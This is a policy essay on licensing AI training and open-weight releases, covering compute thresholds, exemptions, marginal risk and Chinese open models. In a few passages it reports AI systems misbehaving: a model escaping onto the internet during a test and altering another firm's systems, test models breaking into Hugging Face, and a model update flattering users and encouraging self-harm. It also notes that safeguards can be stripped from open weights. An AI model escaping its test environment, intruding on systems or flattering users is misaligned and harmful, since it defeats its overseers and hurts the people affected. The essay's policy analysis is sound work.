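| Gladstone plan, example tiers | 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP | Yes, with a ban in the top tier | Probably barred from 10^24 |
| ControlAI's brief | Compute thresholds plus intelligence benchmarks | Yes, through a developer licence | Developer must keep the model safe "after development" |
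| Belfield | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Yes, eventually | Separate approval |

### What a training licence means for open release

A licence to train a model does not settle whether the developer may publish it. If the licence has no conditions about release, the developer could post the weights on the day training finished. Officials would have judged the model before it existed, from its size and the developer's plans, and would have no power over its release once they could test it. Belfield avoids this with a separate "release gate", at which regulators would decide on deployment using independent tests.

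A licence could instead restrict publication from the start. ControlAI's requirement that models remain safe after development would be very difficult for an open-weight developer to meet, since anyone could remove the safeguards. The Gladstone plan would make developers in its third tier protect their weights, and Mowshowitz infers that they could not publish them either. He thinks first-tier models could be open and that the cutoff for open release would fall somewhere in the second tier. If a law required licensees to protect their weights from theft but did not say that this duty ends on release, it might ban open-weight frontier models without the legislature having debated a ban.

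The United States briefly used a training-compute threshold to license exports of model weights. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an export rule of January 2025 covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government later rescinded it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a foreign laboratory, but not to publish them.

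Controls on chips could, in theory, still affect a model after publication. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that perform only a licensed amount of training or inference (running a finished model) before they need new permission. A regulator could turn off a model, including downloaded copies running on such chips, by withholding that permission. But the scheme would have to cover almost every chip able to run the model, including those in hospitals and on researchers' desks, and it would need some way to tell which model a chip was running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that metering on the chip still requires research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the chips to spread widely.

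### Cheaper training, distillation and fine-tuning

A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A trained its model with 3×10^26 FLOP. After one year at the slowest rate, another developer could match it with 10^26 FLOP, without needing a licence that applies only above that figure. At the fastest rate, 5×10^24 FLOP would be enough. The compute needed would fall to Nonprofit C's 10^23 FLOP in about seven years at the slowest rate and two at the fastest.

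Defenders of compute rules reply that the same improvements also help the largest developers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that governing the moving frontier will probably be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that large investors discover new capabilities first, so governments that supervise these investors get some warning and can use the best models to prepare defences.

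*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that how much a better model helps defenders depends on whether the danger is relative or absolute. In hacking, defenders with a better model may find and fix the flaws that an older model could exploit. A better model helps less against biological weapons, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen remains dangerous even after a better one appears. *Increased Compute Efficiency* concedes that oversight and defences may both be inadequate if a model lets individuals cause significant harm.

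The two sides also want to move the threshold in opposite directions. Belfield expects it to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems, while *The Closing Window* says it must fall as dangerous models become cheaper to train. If the threshold started at 10^26 and fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 1.2×10^24 after four years. If it instead doubled every six months, roughly the rate at which Ansari says frontier training compute has grown, it would be about 2.6×10^28. The higher threshold would leave out most universities but also miss efficient dangerous models, while the lower one would cover more of both.

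Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is another gap in compute licensing. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) attributes the lower training costs of Chinese open-weight models partly to distillation and partly to more efficient designs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and that labs with less compute try to compensate by using it more efficiently.

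Publishing a model makes distillation harder to stop, because the original developer cannot monitor downloaded copies. A law could count the compute used to produce AI-generated training data, as the definition in Keep the Future Human does. Officials would then have to trace where a developer's data came from, which is much harder than measuring a training run.

A licence on runs above 10^26 FLOP would not cover C either, since its fine-tuning uses a thousandth of that amount. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay below a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and using more compute to answer each question, as reasoning models do. That extra compute might cut the training compute needed for a given capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24.

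The Gladstone plan partly addresses this by moving a second-tier model into the third tier if it scores 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. C's run is exactly at the second tier's threshold, so if C had to test its version of A's model, the model might well move up and C could not publish it. But the test comes after training, and someone who fine-tuned the same model with 10^22 FLOP would not have to test it unless the law also counted A's compute.

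Ansari also summarises a paper by Alexander (2026) on the "efficiency shock" from highly capable open-weight models. Alexander argues that these models make controls on computing power partly obsolete, because people no longer depend on a few cloud providers to use them. The controls do seem only partly obsolete. Someone can run one copy of a small model at home, but a criminal group would still need a lot of hardware to run thousands of copies of a large model at once. Ansari thinks training thresholds help decide which models to examine, but cannot govern what happens after training.

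### Shared supercomputers and university accounts

The one advantage for B of licensing before training is that, if officials refuse, B finds out before it has spent its grant on a model it cannot release. Delay could still end the project, because supercomputing centres usually allocate time in advance. If B has the machine for six months and needs it for four, permission must come within the first two months for B to finish.

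If data centres had to be licensed, the public supercomputer's operator would have to hold the licence and answer for its users' runs. It already records much of what it would need, including chip-hours, power and network traffic. Telling AI training apart from other scientific computing is harder. Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulations or molecular modelling, and that no published study measures how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Software that combines several signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

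Even 95% accuracy would create a lot of work for an operator. Suppose the machine runs 200 large jobs a year and two of them train AI models. If the software were equally accurate on both kinds of job, it would wrongly flag about ten of the other 198, so most of the jobs it flagged would be ordinary science. Operators could instead ask users to declare AI training in advance, which would be simpler for honest projects such as B but would not catch dishonest ones.

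Universities that rent from cloud companies would face similar checks if a law extended them to domestic customers. One design that Ansari describes would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Performing 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours on H100s running at their peak rate. A university with 100 research groups, each using 300,000 chip-hours, would pass that figure if the groups shared an account, even though no group had come close to training a frontier model. Counting each project separately would solve this but would make a large run easier to split up. B's member universities could divide a run among several providers, and no provider would see the total.

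C would need at least 28,000 chip-hours, too few for any provider to notice. If the law counted A's compute toward C's total, the provider would have to inspect its customers' files to find out which model C had loaded.

The direct cost of chip rules might be small. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that one set of proposed rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 5% increase in about seven weeks.

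Rules meant to stop more efficient training methods from undermining the thresholds could restrict universities more than a training licence would. The Gladstone plan discusses controls on publishing AI capabilities research and gives FlashAttention, a technique that speeds up a central calculation in language models, as an example. Mowshowitz, who supports licensing large runs, thinks this goes too far. Under such controls, a university group that had never trained a model above any threshold might need permission to publish a paper on how to train one more efficiently.

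## Should open-weight models be exempt?

Lawmakers could avoid many of these difficulties by leaving open-weight models out of a licensing law. The EU and the United States already exempt some of them from rules lighter than licensing. The European exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to worry regulators, while the American one reportedly applies no matter how powerful the model is.

### The exemptions that exist

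The EU's AI Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to firms that build on the model. Providers can skip both if they release the model under copyright terms that let anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a policy on complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

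This relief does not extend to models that present systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory that published a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP would save some paperwork, but Company A and Consortium B would have the same duties as a closed developer, including evaluations and incident reports. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that Europe could still end up with a two-tier system, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones get very little. Above the threshold, that could happen only through weak enforcement. To prevent it below the threshold, the Commission would have to notice that a small, efficient model was dangerous and designate it as a systemic risk.

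The American review framework of August 2026 is unpublished, so public knowledge of it comes from what people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August told reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either. In the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) wrote that "state of the art" refers to skill at cybersecurity and hacking, and that the review would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He described the exemption as applying to open models made by American companies. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV Profit carried as *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, added that Chinese open models would not be tested either. Both accounts fit a definition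 that covers only closed models.

The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell's (2026) Daily Signal article, *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models later. Axios also reported a clause under which nothing in the framework restricts open models after release, but it offers open-weight developers little protection because any review would come before release.

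A covered company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model for up to 30 days, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. A company could avoid these requirements by publishing its weights on the first day. If it instead sold hosted access for three months and then published the weights, its model would be closed during those months and might need a review. The exemption could therefore discourage staged release.

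### The case for an exemption

The exemption followed a lobbying campaign. More than 250 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and hosted by Microsoft. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI had signed the letter by the end of that weekend, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to have declined.

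The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many researchers look for flaws. They say that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They conclude that the government should not ban open weights and should avoid "premature restrictions" on them. They also favour rigorous evaluation, so the letter is better evidence against a ban than for an exemption from testing.

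Outside scrutiny is a benefit of open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model allowed independent safety research on a system near the frontier. But scrutiny of published weights comes after release. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can find some serious flaws without the weights, though research on a model's internal workings usually needs them.

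The evidence on defenders' access is stronger. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were running with their cyber refusals reduced for a test. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the defenders were using commercial models that restricted the capabilities they needed. The firm adds that commercial AI companies regularly refuse work such as authorised security testing, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do it. Closed developers could instead offer vetted defenders fuller access, but a company under attack might not have time to apply.

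This argument is weaker outside cybersecurity. In a July post for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Software companies can repair a flaw in days, so open models might help defenders more in cybersecurity but help attackers more in biology.

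Supporters of an exemption also argue that licensing protects the largest companies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case early, in June 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train, and argued that licensing would delay the spread of such models by a few years at most, until too many people could afford to train one. Meanwhile, it would leave a handful of companies in control. If thousands of applications relied on one company's model, a single security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant whom that model rated poorly might be rejected everywhere. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who lacked expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that open models carry their own risks and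 need guardrails.

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, makes a similar objection to pre-release approval. According to Fortune (2026), he predicts long queues of models waiting for approval at "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

Closed developers would gain from rules that burden open ones, so it is reasonable to suspect their motives. But many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that people use with open models, so they have a commercial interest in the opposite result. Whether a developer releases its weights is also a poor guide to its size. An exemption for open weights would help Meta, one of the world's richest companies, and do nothing for a start-up with ten employees and a closed model. If the aim is to protect small developers, a law can exempt them directly, whether or not they publish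 their weights.

### The case against an exemption

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues that a decision to publish weights does not change what a model can do. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay for Tech Policy Press, he gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, about four weeks after it began selling access to the model. It also planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported definition, version 1.2 would be exempt because of that plan, even if it behaved exactly like 1.1. (Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its closed models either, because they were not advanced enough.)

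MacCarthy also replies to the objection that reviewing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Tech Brew thinks this objection is probably one reason for the American exemption. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. This is only partly convincing, since closed developers can monitor their customers. A better answer is that officials can test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

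MacCarthy disputes the objection that nobody could enforce a ban on a model that had failed its review. He replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. Determined criminals would still find copies, but ordinary companies would stay away. The size of frontier models supports his argument. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so many users would need a host. The argument is much weaker for a small model that can run on a laptop.

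In his post setting out Anthropic's current position, Amodei says the company has never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he wants testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks to be mandatory before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He would use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier. Three years earlier, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) took a less permissive position, arguing that developers should not, at least initially, open-source models whose extreme risks outweighed the benefits.

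Mishcon de Reya thinks that Anthropic has the right structure but that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. Anthropic's legislative proposal also falls short of Amodei's principle, because the size tests in its June 2026 framework would leave out A, however capable A's weights were.

An exemption for open-weight models would create the strongest incentive problem among companies that have not yet decided how to release a model. An established closed developer would be unlikely to publish its weights to avoid a review. If it earned $1.2 billion a year from its models, a 30-day delay would cost it at most about $100 million, far less than the business it would lose by publishing them. A company that expected little revenue from hosting might publish its weights to skip the review, gain users quickly and make money from support or cloud services. If its model would probably fail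 a review, the exemption would encourage the kind of release that regulators most wanted to prevent.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Many supporters of an exemption argue that an open model adds little to the harm people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others, provides a framework for assessing this added, or marginal, risk. The framework covers deliberate misuse and compares open models with closed models or older technologies, such as web search.

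Suppose A wants to know whether its weights would help criminals write fraudulent emails. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists steps A could follow. A would first describe the criminals and their aims, then work out how much of this fraud happens without open models and how well spam filters and banks already stop it. Next it would gather evidence on how much the open model adds, judge how hard it would be to strengthen the defences, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. A might well find that the model adds little, because criminals already have plenty of tools for writing convincing emails.

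Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk for most of them. That is a fair criticism of the studies, but missing evidence does not show that the risk is low. One of the paper's examples of low marginal risk was using AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically. That example looks badly dated after the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview found two years later, though the co-authors had expected the risk to change as models improved.

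The framework also helps in judging arguments against open weights. MacCarthy cites a researcher who asked an open model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The example shows that users can remove safeguards. Measuring how much the model adds would require checking whether its answer was correct and more useful than what a library or an existing chatbot provides.

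Whether publishing a model's weights appears to add risk can depend on the baseline. If the comparison is with a closed model, the relevant baseline is what an attacker can get out of the service that provides it. This could be much less than the closed model's full ability, because the service refuses dangerous requests and may report the user. Publishing the weights could therefore add risk even if both models score equally on a test of dangerous biology. Comparing the model with weights already available for download avoids this problem, but only if the other developers' weights get the same dangerous fine-tuning, which OpenAI did not give them when it tested gpt-oss.

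Developers also choose their own baselines, and those who want to publish a model have a reason to choose high ones. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with baselines. Small developers would struggle to do so because they cannot get versions of closed models with the refusals removed. A government testing body could ask the developers of closed models for those versions, measure one baseline for each kind of misuse, and use it for every application. It might have to keep the details secret, since a precise account of what attackers can already do would help them.

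Even if regulators measured each release against an accurate baseline, small increases in risk would add up over successive releases. Suppose regulators would tolerate a release that added a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack. If ten developers each published such a model, and the added risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. After thirty releases it would be about 26%. The marginal-risk argument therefore makes more sense for a developer deciding on one release than for a government writing an exemption that every developer will use.

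A fixed limit on dangerous capability would prevent this accumulation, but it could become too strict. Tse and colleagues point out that the same model is less dangerous to a society with better defences, such as compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A regulator could review the limit every year or so and raise it when defences had improved. It should be much more reluctant to raise the limit just because another developer had released a more dangerous model, since the limit would then work like a moving baseline. However, refusing a model does bring less benefit when people can already download an equivalent.

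### Three ways to treat open weights

The table assumes that A's model is capable enough for testing to matter, and applies each approach to a hypothetical review before release.

| Approach | Small open model | A's published weights | The same model, kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | No review | No review | Review |
| Partial exemption, ending at a compute threshold | No review | Review | Review |
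| Equal treatment above a capability level | No review | Review | Review |

A full exemption would undermine the review of closed models too, because an open model with the same abilities could soon be released without review. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models trail the frontier by about three months, while Casper and colleagues cite a lag of 6 to 12 months.

A partial exemption like Europe's is easy to apply and works well for A and B. But an efficient developer could reach dangerous capabilities below the compute threshold and keep the exemption unless officials intervened. Europe's exemption covers only documentation, so little is lost if the wrong developer gets it. An exemption from safety review would be a much larger concession.

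The evidence best supports treating open and closed models equally above a capability level, mainly because most of the benefits described in the industry letter do not depend on exempting the most dangerous models. The signatories say that organisations should keep frontier-scale models for frontier problems and use efficient, specialised ones elsewhere. The Manhattan Institute wants many more American open releases but would also test them first. It proposes that Congress let leading laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they commit to regularly publishing capable open-weight models that have each passed an independent risk evaluation.

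Equal treatment should mean that both kinds of model face a review, but the conditions need not be identical. Suppose A's model gives dangerous help in 1 of 1,000 attempts with its safeguards and 400 of 1,000 without them. A regulator could reasonably license the hosted service and refuse to license the weights. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend that an open model count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, even though some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

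One part of their scheme would bring back the moving baseline, because the depth of evaluation would depend on how far a model is behind the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well behind. If closed models improved quickly, a later open model could get a lighter check than an earlier one that was equally able to help an attacker. Their fixed red lines for unacceptable risks would limit the damage if the lighter checks could detect that a model had crossed one.

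Critics can fairly object that testing models without safeguards might amount to a ban on open frontier models. That depends on whether developers can keep dangerous abilities out of the weights. One method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for later users to recover. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering did not work when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later, for example through a search tool.

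Filtering is less promising for hacking, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. An open-weight developer might therefore pass a biology test and still fail a cyber test. Cybersecurity is also where defenders have the best case for open weights, so a regulator might have to accept more risk there than in biology, or give defenders a head start through staged release.

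A capability rule also needs a way to find the models it covers without fully testing every model on the internet. Officials could require short standard tests of every model trained with more than a modest amount of compute, and fully review only those that did well on the dangerous tasks. They could also investigate smaller models when outside researchers reported surprising abilities. If A's weights had passed review with their safeguards removed, the approval could cover most organisations like Nonprofit C, because officials would already have considered what the model could do without refusals. C would need its own review only if it added a dangerous capability that A's version lacked.

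## What can a national licence do about weights published abroad?

A regulator in Washington can refuse Company A permission to publish its weights, but it can't stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing. If people can download a Chinese model that is about as capable, the refusal burdens Company A and leaves the danger roughly unchanged. Economists call a similar effect leakage, as when a carbon tax in one country moves polluting factories to another. Leakage is part of the case for exempting domestic open models, but it is a problem for every kind of licence, whether the licence covers the developer, the model or the computing power.

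Congress could write a law that covers foreign developers, as S.5616 would have done by covering any sufficiently large model that Americans could use. But a fine of $1 million a day would have little effect on a company with no staff or property in the United States. Many Chinese models would also fall below the compute threshold, which is 10^26 FLOP in most American bills. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, and that DeepSeek used about 4.2×10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both are less than a tenth of the threshold, so an American company could also publish a model of that size without a licence.

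### How far open models trail

Leakage depends on how soon a downloadable model matches the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The scores are imprecise, and the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159.

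In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking, the only skill the study covered, as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The tests included separate hacking tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind.

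The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more alarmed. Its report, published on 20 November with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejects the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The foreword cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. This doesn't really contradict Epoch AI, because a model can catch up at one skill while trailing across a wider set of tests. The developer competes with Zhipu, so an independent test would be better evidence.

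| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026 | Building exploits | About 5 months |

The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag seven or eight months. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

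### What a refusal would delay

Suppose a closed American model acquires a dangerous skill on 1 January, and Company A is ready to publish weights with the same skill on 1 March. If Chinese developers are four months behind the closed model, they publish weights with that skill on 1 May. Refusing Company A a licence then delays public access by two months. The delay would be four months only if Company A could have published on 1 January.

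If A is behind the Chinese developers, refusing A a licence delays nothing. This may usually be the case at present. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines have published weights, but considers their models worse than the Chinese ones.

A slow procedure puts A at a greater disadvantage. If A applied under S.5616 on 1 March and won its appeal only after the full 280 days, in early December, people would already have been downloading the Chinese equivalent for seven months.

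The calculation changes if Chinese developers depend on American models or chips. The White House's science director has said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that tighter controls on rented chips and better defences against distillation could together widen the gap to about nine months. In the example, Chinese weights would then arrive on 1 October, and refusing A would delay access by seven months instead of two.

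However, most of that extra delay would come from the controls on chips and distillation. A licence to publish weights would not stop a Chinese company from opening fraudulent accounts with a closed developer. It would help only by keeping A's own weights from being freely available for distillation. The dependence is also only partial. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, and a US commission quoted in The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* concluded that China can innovate near the frontier "despite significant compute constraints".

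Even a short delay could be worthwhile. The hypothetical model described earlier does $2.4 billion of damage over two years if A publishes it immediately. If a refusal delays the capability by four months and nothing else changes, the damage falls only to $2 billion. If defenders also use those months to fix enough flaws to halve the later damage, it falls to $1 billion. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what defenders do during the delay.

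Defenders would have to get security fixes installed quickly, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A four-month delay would help even less against a biological threat if vaccines take years.

### American firms already use Chinese weights

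The House committees spent seven months examining why American companies choose Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and held classified briefings and private meetings with agencies and researchers. According to Uren, the companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

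The committees' broadest evidence on use comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.) eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a similar figure from July, but for Chinese models, whether open or closed. It also cites an estimate that their share had been below 10% a year earlier.

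These figures are a poor guide to the whole market. The committees warn that they could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter's data leave out companies that run the weights on their own machines. The data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have the opposite effect. The figures also count tokens rather than spending. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and if that maximum gap applied to every request, the 60% of tokens going to the cheaper models would account for only about 5% of spending.

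The evidence weakens the case for licensing only American open weights. Customers have moved to Chinese models, mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, even though American developers are free to publish. A licence that delayed American releases would give customers another reason to switch. The committees instead want a national programme that would help American developers publish competitive weights by giving them public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to frontier models for training.

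### Tools that reach foreign weights

Procurement bans, such as the CHINA FIREWALL Act, use the government's power as a customer. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and that the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work. They also want to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Procurement bans are fairly easy to enforce because an agency can refuse to pay, but the rest of the economy can still use the same weights.

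A duty on American hosts to stop serving dangerous models would also cover foreign weights, and it would affect many ordinary businesses. Airbnb, for example, has said it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. People could still run a model privately, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

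An import restriction on published weights would have to control a downloadable file. The committees compare Chinese AI with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove, but they concede that a model is harder to trace because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They therefore also recommend an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Any outright ban on freely available weights would also raise a free-speech problem.

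An international agreement would apply to the foreign developer before publication. It is the only one of these tools that could keep the next model off the internet altogether, but the other government would have to enforce it.

None of these proposals is written with universities in mind, so their effect on them depends on the general terms. Suppose a Consortium B university runs Kimi K2.6 on its own computers for a Defense Department contract and for a study funded by a general research grant. It also uses the model in a course through an American cloud host.

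| Tool | Defence contract | Grant-funded study | Course through a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use in federal systems and contracts | Must change models | Probably continues | Probably continues |
| Order for hosts to withdraw the model | Continues | Continues | Loses access |
| Import restriction covering downloads | Keeps its copy unless the law also bans possession | Same | Probably loses access |
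| Agreement to stop future releases | Keeps its copy but gets no successor | Same | Same, while the host keeps serving it |

Read literally, a ban on buying Chinese models with cybersecurity grants would let a university download the weights for free but not pay a host to run them. This would be harder on universities with less computing power. An overly broad contract ban could also stop federally funded researchers from looking for hidden flaws in Chinese models, although the committees want someone to evaluate those models systematically. Congress could avoid this by exempting testing on isolated machines.

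### Could foreign developers hold back too?

The leakage objection assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing whatever they build. By July 2026 analysts already thought Chinese policy might soon change, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could also restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models.

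These changes are real, but they don't show that an American licence would have caused them. Chinese companies were responding to signals from their own government, which already has filing rules for some AI services. The export ban was still a draft, and Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's weights in August. If Beijing finalised the ban, China might become the stricter of the two countries on open-weight models that can be used for hacking, and Chinese officials would have to worry about American models entering the country.

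Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, and so should try to keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If a larger lead is always needed, this argument can postpone a licence forever, even while the measured lead is growing. A licensing law could set the condition in advance, for instance by letting officials refuse a licence to release weights only if no equally capable model was already available to download.

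That condition would limit leakage, but like any moving baseline, it would let the least cautious developer, in this case a foreign one, decide what Americans could publish. An agreement with China to set the same limit in both countries could prevent this. But Chinese officials would have little reason to accept one while the United States reviewed its closed models and exempted its open ones, because any capability they kept Alibaba from publishing could still be released in an American open model.

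## Would universities and nonprofit labs be covered?

A university with a thousand Nvidia H100 chips would need about eight years to train a model large enough for the main American bills to cover it. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so the cluster would perform 4×10^17 operations per second. At that speed it would take roughly 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and 2,900 days to reach the American bills' threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

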